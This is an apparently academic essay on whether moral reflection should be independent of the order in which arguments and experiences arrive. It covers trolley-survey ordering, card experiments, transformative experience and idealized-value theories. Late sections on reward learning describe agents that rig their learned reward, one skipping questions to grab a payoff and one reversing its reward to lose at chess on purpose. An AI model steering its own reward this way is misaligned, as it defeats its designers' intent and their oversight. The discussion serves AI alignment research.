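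One question in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's studies already meets this standard, because they asked about the Doctrine of the Double Effect only after people had seen both cases. The gap between 62% and 46% in 2012 was therefore an ordering effect, but it did not recur in 2015. The large, repeatable shift in ratings of Switch could be an updating effect, while the evidence for an ordering effect is much weaker.

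Philosophers were probably not learning much, though. In the 2015 study, 77% of them already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine. When they read about Switch, most could have predicted that a case like Push would follow, and those in the reflection group were told to think about variants. If the effect came from learning something new, it should have been smaller among people who already knew the cases, and it was not. They may have needed a reminder of Push before it could influence them, but that would mean they hadn't been thinking of it, not that they had learned something new about ethics.

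A desire for consistency could also produce the effect. In a second type of problem, the 2015 study asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people. One program would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a 1/4 chance of saving everyone. When such a problem came first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble if the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79% if they were described as deaths. People then faced a similar problem with the other description, and their choices were closer to those the first description had encouraged.

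Someone who notices that the two problems are alike has good reason to answer them the same way. But the wording has already influenced her first answer, so answering consistently carries that influence into the second. To correct this, she should reconsider her first answer once she has seen both descriptions. The woman who replaced her first intuitions about helping relatives and strangers with judgments that fitted a principle made a similar mistake.

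Horne and Livengood warn that a ban on every order-sensitive source would also rule out memory, testimony and perception. The size of an order effect therefore matters more than its existence. A shift of about 20 percentage points in the share of people who treat two well-known cases alike is large. Someone who suspects that order has distorted her judgment of a color can look again in better light, but she has no such independent check on a moral question.

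### Drawing cards

These experiments are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows how much a moral intuition should count. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, avoids this problem by using cards. A participant knows that a computer has chosen one of two decks with equal probability. In one version of the experiment, the first deck has six blue cards and four orange ones, and the second has the reverse. The participant sees four cards from the chosen deck, each drawn at random and put back, and after each one states how likely it is that the chosen deck is the mostly blue one.

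Each participant saw several sequences of three blue cards and one orange card, with the orange card second, third or last. The correct final answer is about 69% whatever the order. Because Sarnoff compares answers given after all four cards, any difference between them comes from the order of the cards, not from updating on different evidence.

When the orange card came last, people's final answers were about 10 percentage points lower on average than when it came earlier. Whether it came second or third made almost no difference. Most of the effect came from 14 of the 47 people, whom Sarnoff's statistical model grouped together. Their answers were about 38 points lower when the orange card came last, and they often concluded then that the cards came from the mostly orange deck, despite having seen three blue cards. The other 33 showed almost no order effect. In a version with eight cards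 of one color and two of the other, 11 of 48 people were in the order-dependent group. Sarnoff left out participants who made mistakes in at least half of their decisions, so order dependence may be more common in the population.

The overreaction was also brief. When an orange card followed two blue ones, answers were about 9 points lower than when the orange card had come earlier, but one more blue card almost eliminated the difference.

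Sarnoff also tested whether a person's current credence contains everything that matters from her earlier evidence. Sometimes participants reached a credence such as 70% by seeing cards, and sometimes the experiment gave them that credence. They then saw one more card. If only the current credence mattered, that card should have had the same effect in both situations. But people generally gave more extreme answers when they had reached the credence by seeing cards. In the version with six cards of one color, the average difference was about 7 points after a blue fourth card.

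People in the order-independent majority showed this difference too, so they were not just updating their latest credence by a commutative rule. Sarnoff's evidence suggests that they looked at the whole set of cards each time. This resembles incremental merging, where the reasoner returns to the complete list of inputs whenever a new one arrives. The screen made this easy by displaying every card drawn so far, but someone reflecting on moral arguments has no such display unless she keeps notes.

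### From minutes to years

Participants in these studies typically spent 30 to 90 seconds on each moral case, and the researchers did not retest them a month later. A single questionnaire probably has no lasting effect on a professional philosopher's views. But if her verdict on Switch depends on what she happened to read just before, she may give different answers on Monday and Friday without knowing why. Her judgments would then be unreliable evidence for a theory, even if no order effect lasted.

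Whether such effects fade or grow over the years depends on what she does next. If she keeps revisiting the same cases in different orders, and discusses them with colleagues who met them in other orders, the influence of any one order may largely disappear, as the effect of an orange card did. But her early verdicts may also affect what she reads next. The experiments can't detect this, because the researchers chose every case the participants saw.

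The trolley experiments also used short cases rather than arguments with premises that people could check, so they provide little evidence of how someone would respond to the arguments that strangers' claims equal those of our family (p) and that we owe our family more (q). Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning students on an ethics course to read the same arguments for p and for q in one of two orders. At the end of the term, all the students would read an argument that p and q cannot both be true and say which they would give up. The researchers would ask again a year later and record what the students had read since. If the two groups differed only in the second survey and had read different things during the year, the early order would probably have affected their values by changing which arguments they looked for.

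## Experiences and reflections that change the person who values

A student who read the argument for p first can go back and read the arguments in the other order. If she becomes a parent, she can't go back in the same way, and the experience may change what she cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without having it, such as what it is like to love a child of her own, and also changes what she values. Paul thinks such experiences are hard to choose rationally, because a person can't imagine the result well enough beforehand to judge it, and afterward she will judge it by different values.

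### Two lives in two orders

Ruth is 25. She wants to adopt a child and to spend twenty years in a religious order that admits women of any age and lets them leave. She could adopt a daughter now and join the order at 45, when the daughter has grown up. Or she could join now, leave at 45 and adopt then.

If she adopts first, she joins the order already knowing how it feels to put one person ahead of everyone else. When the sisters ask her to see each stranger as somebody's child, she can extend to strangers what she feels for her daughter. If she joins the order first, she learns to give everyone the same attention before she has been especially attached to anyone. When she then adopts, no later experience tempers her attachment to her daughter.

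We can state the difference exactly with a toy model. Let w be the weight she gives to a family member's interests compared with a stranger's. At w = 1 she accepts p, that strangers' claims equal those of our family, and above 1 she accepts q, that we owe our family more. Suppose w starts at 2, parenthood adds 4, and the order halves whatever partiality she has at that point.

| Order of experiences | At 25 | At 45 | At 65 |
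|---|---|---|---|
| Child, then religious order | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Religious order, then child | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The religious order lowers w by 3 in the first life but by only 1 in the second, because parenthood has not yet raised w. The two changes would commute if both added a fixed amount to w or both multiplied w by a fixed amount, but Ruth can't choose how either experience will affect her.

Neither of Ruth's lives contains a false belief or an invalid step, and the repairs that worked for beliefs don't help her. She can keep a complete diary in both lives, but when she reads it at 65 she already weighs her family at 3 or at 5, depending on which life she has led. Someone who heard a lecture too early could return to it once she had the ideas it used, but Ruth can't return to the order as a woman who has never had a child.

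A moral realist who takes w to be an estimate of how much more we really owe our families can fairly conclude that at least one of the two results is wrong. But the realist still has to explain which experience misled her, and nothing in the two lives shows which one did.

### A judge who has lived every life

Some philosophers have looked for a standpoint outside any one life. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her, including what each would be like. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. They also explain that several versions ask what the informed self would *advise*, because what she wants for herself may not suit someone who knows less. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look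 up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her already knows and has no wish to look it up.

Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* why information should matter on a theory that bases a person's good on her desires. If someone wants a thing only because she has the wrong idea of it, her desire is in a sense not for that thing. He compares the informed self to a careful taster of ice cream, who cleanses her palate between flavors and varies the order in which she tries them so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't decide which flavor she likes best.

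Sobel had argued in 1994 that whole lives don't allow such a test. One of his examples is a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, the informed self would have to experience each one as somebody who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first. As Muehlhauser and Williamson present it, the argument relies on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. A judge who lived all the lives in turn would be in Ruth's position, because each life would affect how she experienced the later ones.

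The judge could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end. She would then start every life from the same state, so the order wouldn't affect how she experienced each one. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be too unlike living it for her to judge it well. The process might also drive her mad. Even if it doesn't, her final comparison will depend on the values she has when the memories return. If Ruth's judge weighs family at 2 at that moment, she may find the mother too partial and the nun too cold, and a judge who gives family a different weight could reach another verdict.

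Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices like Ruth's, such as between a religious and a secular life. Each path would give a person different loves and aversions, and she would come to value parts of whichever life she chose. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, describes two of its objections. One is that the informed self may care about things the actual person does not care about. A tactless woman's informed self needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may care as little about what her informed self wants as a person who hates chocolate cares about what a chocolate-loving version of herself would order.

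The other objection is that an advisor may be unable to compare the two lives. It takes a different kind of person to fully appreciate a life of close attention to other people than to fully appreciate a life of determined obtuseness. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely between them that she might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

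Norlin notes that Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person is *capable* of knowing, the account might still hold. But what Ruth is capable of appreciating depends on what she has already lived through, so under this weaker account the answer for her at 45 could depend on which life she tried first.

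Rosati also doubts that a person's informed self could properly tell her what kind of person to be, since it starts from her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among her motivations. If Ruth at 25 wishes she were less partial, her informed self can take that wish into account. This gives her a reason to prefer the first life, which leaves her at 3, but only as long as she keeps the ideal, which parenthood may also change.

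### Reports, parliaments and imperfect judges

A judge might read reports of the experiences instead of having them. Anton Tupa argues in his 2006 doctoral thesis that one can assess a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view, according to *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of Sobel's 1994 argument. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines simulated copies of a person who have different experiences and write up what they learned. One suggested experiment is to find out what she would value if she had read certain philosophers after a certain blog instead of before it.

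Reports would solve much of the problem of order. Ruth would stay 25 and keep her present values, and if she treated the reports as evidence and updated by a commutative rule, the order in which she read them would not matter. But she would miss whatever Paul thinks only experience can teach. She could learn that most mothers and most nuns are glad of their choice, but each woman would be judging by values she had acquired from her own life.

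*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* suggests that if a copy has insights it can't put into words, the person can hand the decision over to the copy. But Ruth would then have to choose between the copy who adopted first and the copy who joined the order first, which is the choice she wanted help with.

Muehlhauser and Williamson consider giving each person a parliament of copies who developed from different starting times along different paths, and who would vote and trade with each other. Ruth's parliament might include one copy who weighs family at 3 and another who weighs it at 5, and they might settle on 4. Since each path has its own representative, nobody has to live two lives in sequence or forget anything.

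The result then depends on who is in the parliament. If most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". Each member would also lack the experience to compare her own life with all the others, so she might value parts of it too much or too little. Muehlhauser and Williamson therefore defend the parliament only as a way for an AI to learn, well enough to be useful, what is valuable for someone. They accept that such misjudgments might be fatal to a theory of what *makes* something valuable.

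Perhaps Sobel asks too much of the judge. *Against utilitarianism* points out that his argument needs a judge who never errs, and that agents following other moral theories would fail the same test. One could always invent a case where the right act depends on a question that no general method can answer, such as whether a certain program will ever stop running and set off a bomb. If we allow some error, an amnesiac judge can still be useful even if she sometimes contradicts herself. A comment on the outline adds that when informed versions of a person disagree about which of two lives to recommend, we can call the lives incomparable.

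This last suggestion helps Ruth the most. Both of her routes end above 1, so she can accept that she owes her family more and leave open how much more. The suggestion wouldn't help if one route ended at 1 and the other at 5. Vagueness about small differences is tolerable in a full-information account, but someone who wanted to use the account to decide between p and q would get no answer.

### Growing into values

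The report-reader and the parliament are both meant to keep the effects of experience at a distance. Agnes Callard thinks a person can change her values rationally from the inside. Her central idea is aspiration, in which someone works to acquire a value she can't yet fully see. A student in a classical music class may find the symphonies dull and have to promise herself a treat for listening to the end. She listens partly for the treat, but also because she suspects the music is worth more than she can hear in it and wants to become someone who hears it.

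This is how Callard answers the problem of self-creation, in which new values seem either to follow from old ones or not to be one's own doing. The student's old values don't include a love of music, but she works to acquire one. She acts for the sake of a value that she will grasp properly only if she succeeds. She can also check her progress by asking whether she hears more than she did a month ago and whether her teacher agrees.

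Aspiration can depend on order, because what a person can aspire to next depends on what she already values. If Ruth has been a mother for twenty years, she may see the sisters' care for strangers as a larger form of something she knows. If she has spent those years in the religious order instead, she may see something in a friend's devotion to a child that the sisters' life never gave her. She can follow good reasons, take advice and work hard in both lives, and still end at 3 in one and 5 in the other.

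Richard Pettigrew, who co-wrote *Jeffrey Pooling*, treats the choice as a decision on behalf of several selves. A person's past, present and future selves may value the same life differently, so he proposes that she choose by a weighted average of the values they give each life. If she doesn't know what her later selves will value, she can treat that as one more uncertainty and estimate it from other people's testimony, even if she can't imagine the experience. Suppose Ruth expects her selves to rate the two lives as follows, out of 10.

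| Life | Self at 25 | Self at 45 | Self at 65 | Equal weights | Double weight for the last self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child first | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Religious order first | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

With equal weights she should adopt first, but if the self at 65 gets double weight she should join the order first. Either way, she can choose a sequence of experiences as she would choose a career, knowing that it will affect what she later cares about. The two lives still end with different values, but the averaging doesn't require them to match.

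The calculation requires the selves to use a common scale. Muehlhauser and Williamson liken this problem to that of comparing different people's well-being. An 8 from a contented mother may not mean the same as an 8 from the woman who has yet to choose. Ruth must also set the weights, and at 45 she may want to change them.

### An accident of timing

Now suppose Ruth doesn't choose. She writes to an adoption agency and to the order on the same day, and the agency happens to answer first. At 65 she gives her family three times as much weight as strangers, and she knows it would have been five times if the order had answered first. The speed of the mail has nothing to do with what strangers are owed. So, according to the objection, the process gives her no reason to trust its result.

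Callard's account offers a partial answer, since Ruth worked at both lives and the mail only determined which came first. But she would have worked just as hard in the other order. Her approval of how she turned out doesn't help either. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that such approval is too easy to get. Someone who could brainwash a person into wanting only to make paperclips could probably also make that person regard the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

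Carlsmith gives a more ordinary example. An altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. If he reads it, he will think it showed him a better way to live, and if he doesn't, he will go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. Knowing this in advance doesn't tell him which view is right.

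A method of persuasion may be suspect if it would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have convinced his audience of the opposite just as easily, they have reason to distrust what he convinced them of. But as Carlsmith notes, ordinary attachments are partly like this too. A person who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to another town. If the agency had called a week later, Ruth would have adopted and loved a different girl, and nobody thinks she should therefore trust her love for her daughter less.

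The objection is therefore strongest where Ruth claims more than an attachment. Her love for her daughter doesn't imply that other people should love the girl as much. But she uses the weight of 3 to divide her savings between her family and famine relief, and she may offer it as an answer to what strangers can fairly expect. That answer is no more reliable than the 5 she would have given otherwise, and she should be as unsure of it as the gap between the two suggests.

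### Many end points

Carlsmith's main target is the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of her would value it. This view would be easy to apply to a robot with a goal written into its code, because an engineer could give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same. People's values are not written down anywhere like that. On this view, a person's values are whatever the idealization produces, so nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved them.

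Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the right procedure:

- **Full information.** Even if a person eventually learns every fact, reads every novel and has every experience, she may end with very different values depending on the order. Facts alone also won't settle how to weigh a principle against an intuition that conflicts with it.
- **The procedure she now prefers.** She may be torn between several, and her preference could depend on the weather or on which books she read first. This also leaves her no way to be mistaken about the procedure.
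- **The procedure her idealized self would prefer.** This is circular unless she already knows how to idealize herself, and nearly any procedure could end by approving of itself.

Carlsmith concludes that the person reflecting has to choose. Her possible selves can advise her, but they have only as much authority as she gives them, and some of her choices will create her values rather than discover them. She must make these choices throughout her reflection and can't wait until all the information is in.

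Carlsmith himself discusses two replies. The first is that the many procedures may converge, so that the order in which a person learns and experiences things hardly matters. Convergence would settle the matter, but it is an empirical hope. The second is to tolerate some indeterminacy. Hardly any of a person's idealized selves will want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example, and their agreement about what to avoid can guide her even if they disagree about the rest.

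A commenter on the essay suggests idealizing in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking the next. This protects well against the egoist novel, which takes the altruist in one large step to a view he would now reject, but less well against order effects. In the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, people who moved from Push to Switch through a series of small changes judged Switch far more harshly than those who began with it. A person can therefore approve every step and still reach a view that depends on where she started. The commenter also concedes that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, because they can shift the balance between conflicting desires.

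*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole* largely accepts Carlsmith's conclusion and asks when a person should commit herself. If she never forms convictions, her reflection may never end, and if she forms them all at once, she learns nothing from it. The essay finds no ideal moment in between. Delaying is also a commitment, since by doing so she becomes someone who trusts the procedure more than her present judgment. The essay also accepts that a person may knowingly leave some of her values undefined.

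The choice itself can still depend on order. If Ruth waits until 45 to decide which of her possible selves to follow, she will decide as a mother in one life and as a nun in the other, and may choose differently. Carlsmith explains who has the authority to settle the matter, but the life she has led has also shaped the person with that authority.

### What stays fixed

The argument against order effects assumed that what a person reflects on doesn't change while she reflects. Both experiences change the weight Ruth gives her family, so the assumption is false for that weight unless there is a moral fact about how much more she owes them.

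Adding dates kept the premise true for the light that was on at noon and off at one. We can do the same for Ruth by making her question conditional. "If she adopts first, she will end at 3" and "if she joins the order first, she will end at 5" can both be true, and neither experience changes them. She could learn either one first, perhaps from women who had lived each life, and a commutative rule would bring her to the same beliefs about where the routes lead. She would still have to choose a route using the values she had at 25.

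## What an order-independence requirement on value reflection would cost

Ruth can at least choose her own route. An AI that worked out what people would value after reflection, and acted on the answer, would have to choose a route for them or make sure that the route didn't matter. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes such an AI. It would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges".

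Yudkowsky expected some divergence. Where humanity's future wishes are hard to predict (he calls this "spread"), the AI should leave options open until people decide for themselves. If those wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate at all, it should stop safely. If different reasonable definitions of idealized reflection lead to different stable results, he is content with any of them, as long as the world is a nice place to live. He accepts that a bird chirping in the programmers' window could affect which result we get. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the aim as combining humanity's possible reflective equilibria and finding what has the most coherent support among them.

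So Yudkowsky's AI would sometimes hold back when routes disagree, but he doesn't require them to agree. Nobody seems to have proposed that such a process must be commutative. Wei Dai comes closest in *Morality Isn’t Logical*. He suggests that people who considered moral arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might accept entirely different conclusions. A comment below the post, apparently also his, adds that "sufficiently careful" reasoning must at least be insensitive to order and mood, but he doesn't say how an AI or a person could meet this standard. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* lists order effects among the judgment calls that anyone designing a reflection procedure has to make. What follows therefore analyzes what an explicit requirement could mean, not an existing proposal.

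### Four versions of the requirement

From strongest to weakest, the requirement could be that:

1. **Every step commutes.** Any two inputs lead to the same epistemic state in either order, whatever state the reflector was in when she met them.
2. **The final verdict is the same.** Once she has met everything on a fixed list, she reaches the same conclusions whatever the order.
3. **Paths can always rejoin.** If two orders lead to different states, some further reflection would bring both to the same state. In the theory of rewriting systems, which studies step-by-step rules for transforming expressions, this property is called confluence. For example, one can work out (11 + 9) × (2 + 4) by starting with either bracket, and both routes lead to 120.
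4. **Orders agree in the limit.** Different orders may give different results at any given time, but the difference shrinks toward zero as reflection continues.

The first version implies the second. The second implies that conclusions, at least, can rejoin, since two people partway through the same list can both finish it. The fourth is the weakest in that it never requires agreement at any particular time, but it doesn't follow from the third, because paths that can rejoin may never do so.

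If the arguments never run out, the credence someone approaches can depend on their order even when every pair of arguments commutes. Suppose she starts with even odds on p and hears arguments for and against it that get steadily weaker, adding 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the natural logarithm of her odds. In that order, her credence in p approaches 2/3. If she hears two arguments for p, then one against, then the next two for p, and so on, it approaches about 0.74. Every pair commutes because she multiplies Bayes factors in both cases, but the second order gives a higher credence because she keeps hearing two arguments for p for each one against. With a finite list, both orders would lead to the same credence once she had heard every argument.

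### Checking for order effects

Ten arguments can be met in 3,628,800 different orders. A computer that could simulate a person's entire reflection in one second would need six weeks to try them all.

For the first version, a proof is better than a search because it can cover every state and every list of arguments, as the proof that Bayes factors commute does. Without a proof, a tester can still check a single list from a single starting state by swapping adjacent arguments. Ten arguments form 45 pairs, and a person may meet each pair after any of the 256 possible selections from the other eight, which gives 11,520 swaps to check. If none of them changes the resulting state, every order of the ten arguments leads to the same state.

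The second version has no such shortcut. A swap may change her state halfway through without changing her final verdict, so finding such a swap doesn't show that the verdict depends on order. The tester could sample the orders instead. If 300 random orders all gave the same verdict, he could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orders give a different one. But as many as 36,000 orders could still do so, and someone who wanted a different verdict would need to find only one of them.

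If reflection must eventually stop, the third version can be checked one step at a time, by making sure that whenever two possible next steps diverge, the paths can rejoin. If reflection could go on forever, this check is not enough. Suppose a woman who leans toward p can either swing toward q or commit to p for good, and when she leans toward q, she can either swing back or commit to q for good. After any single step the paths can still rejoin, because if she has swung toward q, she can swing back and commit to p. But if she commits to p on one path and to q on another, those two paths can never rejoin.

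Only a theorem about where reflection leads could establish the fourth version; no amount of testing would be enough. Logical induction has such a theorem for claims that the axioms prove or refute, but moral claims are probably not of that kind.

Nobody can run most of these tests on an actual person, because people can't unhear an argument. An AI could run them on its predictions of people, but Yudkowsky expects those predictions to be approximate. His example is 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something. An AI with predictions like that could estimate how often order matters, but it couldn't confirm that it never does.

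### The three arguments and a late objection

Take again the arguments P (for p) and Q (for q), with r, which rules out accepting both conclusions, and the late argument U, which undermines Q by tracing it to a biased feeling. These four inputs can arrive in 24 orders.

Suppose first that the reflector uses **fixed evidential weights**. P and Q each have a Bayes factor of 4, and r is certain. U has a factor of 1, because it is not evidence about q. In every order, she ends with a credence of 4/9 in each of p and q, as if she had never heard U. This is Weisberg's dilemma again. As in the footbridge case, a factor for U that canceled Q for her would wrongly lower the credence in q of someone who had never heard Q.

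Alternatively, she can **store all her inputs and recompute**. Q has a factor of 4, or 1 if U is on her list. With all four inputs, her credence is 2/3 in p and 1/6 in q, whatever order they arrived in. Her epistemic state is the list, and an unordered list does not depend on the order in which items are added, so she satisfies all four versions. The argument graph with U in it also favored p.

To make her reflection independent of order, a person has to remember every argument, including those she has rejected, and work out how they affect each other. Ten arguments form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the arguments in any group might interact. Her decisions about these interactions must not depend on order either, or the order effect will return.

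Finally, she can **reflect in sequence and favor recent inputs**, using lexicographic revision. Her ranking of worlds doesn't record which views rest on which arguments, so the closest she can come to accepting U is to treat it as a reason to reject q. She ends up accepting p and rejecting q in 14 of the 24 orders, accepting q and rejecting p in five, and accepting both and rejecting r in the other five.

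When U comes last, she always ends with p, so this rule handles a final objection fairly well. But she accepts q in 10 of the 12 orders where Q comes after U, although she has already heard what is wrong with Q. She also overreacts when she hears only Q and then U, concluding that q is false when she should suspend judgment. Schwind and Konieczny quote Daniel Lehmann's distinction between giving up a claim because its source turned out to be unreliable and giving it up because new information contradicts it. Lehmann thinks the two cases need different postulates, and she overreacts because she treats the first as if it were the second.

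She fails the first two versions of the requirement, but whether she satisfies the third depends on whether she may hear arguments again. Any two people with different rankings will end up with the same one if they both reread P and then Q. But they could equally well reread Q and then P, and they would then reach the opposite conclusion when they next heard r. So confluence is worth little if people can reread arguments as they like. She also fails the fourth version. If she keeps hearing P, Q and r in that order, she goes from p alone to both p and q, then to q alone, and never settles.

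She could make even her rule independent of order by working out where each of the 24 orders would lead and accepting only what the results have in common. Yudkowsky's "figuring it both ways and computing the spread" is a similar idea. But the 24 results have only "p or q" in common, so U would not help her decide between p and q.

### Lessons that need preparation

In a course of ten lectures, each of which uses ideas from the one before, only one of the 3,628,800 orders lets a student understand every lecture the first time. Fixed weights don't fit this case, because a lecture would have to affect her equally whether or not she was prepared for it. If she stores the lectures, she can review them once she has the ideas she needs, but she must keep notes she didn't understand when she took them. A student who learns in sequence fails the first two versions, but she can satisfy the third by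 going back to the lectures she didn't understand.

Schwind and Konieczny, who defend commutative rules, think that rules favoring recent inputs are better suited to learning at school and developing scientific theories. They recommend commutative rules for everyday evidence, where newer information isn't necessarily more credible.

The table compares the methods on the four inputs, assuming that she hears each of them once.

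| Method | Result across the 24 orders | Versions satisfied | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 4/9 for p and 4/9 for q in all 24 | All four | Response to undermining, and learning that needs preparation |
| Storing and recomputing | 2/3 for p and 1/6 for q in all 24 | All four | Freedom to forget, and the time to reconsider everything |
| Sequence with recency | p alone in 14, q alone in 5, both in 5 | None | Order independence, and any lasting weight for older arguments |
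| Accepting what all orders share | "p or q" in all 24 | All four | Decisiveness, and the time to work through every order |

None of these methods covers experiences like Ruth's. Her two lives violate the second version, though every step in both may have been rational. To impose the requirement on her, someone would have to keep her from one of the experiences or undo part of its effect.

### A reflector who ignores every argument

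The easiest way to satisfy all four versions of the requirement is to ignore everything, which was also enough to make Jeffrey updates commute. Someone who does this needs no memory and will never show an order effect when tested. The requirement is therefore useless unless she is also required to respond to arguments.

This demand can't be the success postulate, because a person who always believes the newest input can't be commutative. But it would be too weak to demand only that some argument be able to change her mind, since she could then ignore all arguments except one. A more reasonable demand has two parts:

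- A new argument for a claim makes her more confident of it, unless she already has reason to think that the argument is worthless or repeats an old one.
- When she learns that an argument is worthless, she returns to the view she would have had without it.

The reflector who ignores everything fails the first part. Fixed weights satisfy the first part but fail the second, and so does the sequential method when the reflector rejects q on hearing U. Of the methods in the table, only storing and recomputing can satisfy both. Even then, the demand doesn't determine how much each argument should count.

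### Agents that steer what they learn

A learner can also affect the result by choosing what to learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies artificial agents that learn a reward function while already trying to maximize it. A reward function gives a score to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer is final. The banker's reward function would give her 10 and the doctor's 1, so a child who just wants a high score hopes to hear "banker".

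Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that would prevent such a learner from steering the result:

- A learning process is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of actions makes no difference to the reward function it can expect to learn. Write e(h) for the average of the possible reward functions after a complete history h, weighted by the probability that the process gives each of them. At every point, the expected value of e(h) must be the same for every policy the agent could follow from there.
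- A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but can't affect. Formally, P(R | h) is the sum over all possible environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Suppose the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". The process is riggable, since she can choose her career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent is instead equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because both careers are equally likely whichever parent she asks. She can still influence it, because when her parents disagree, her choice of parent determines the answer. If she knows that her parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

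Riggable learning can make an agent behave strangely. In one simulation, both parents were certain to say "doctor", but the agent avoided asking either of them and went straight for the banker's money. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of 1/2, so it expected a score of 4.9. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, it scored −0.1.

Unriggable learning can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss determines which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

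Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions.

Neither unriggability nor commutativity implies the other. If a child takes the career named by the first parent she asks, and each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable. But the order matters. When her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", a child who asks both becomes a banker if she asks her mother first and a doctor if she asks her father first. Under a different rule, she becomes a banker if any parent she asks says "banker", and otherwise a doctor. The order then doesn't matter, but if she knows what each parent will say, she can choose her career by asking only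 one of them, so this process is commutative and riggable.

Uninfluenceable learning is closer to order independence, because it works like Bayesian updating on facts about the world. If the parents would give the same answers in either order, and the order isn't evidence of anything else, it makes no difference whom she asks first.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy. For example, an agent could aim for whatever reward someone would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the process while it is running, it will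 almost certainly be riggable.

### Who chooses the arguments

All four versions of order independence compare different orders of the same arguments, so they don't restrict who chooses the arguments. Suppose the reflector who stores everything and recomputes is certain of r. If an editor shows her only P, her credence in p becomes 2/3, and if he shows her only Q, her credence in q becomes 2/3. If he shows her both, her credence in each is 4/9, and he can raise her credence in p back to 2/3 by adding U. She would pass every test of order independence with each of these lists.

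Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning don't solve this problem either, because both properties concern the learner's own actions, and the editor is part of her environment. If she knows that he favors p, she can suspect that he has left out arguments for q, but she can't work out what they are or how strong they are. In coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would be the editor, because it would have to decide which arguments its extrapolated people meet.
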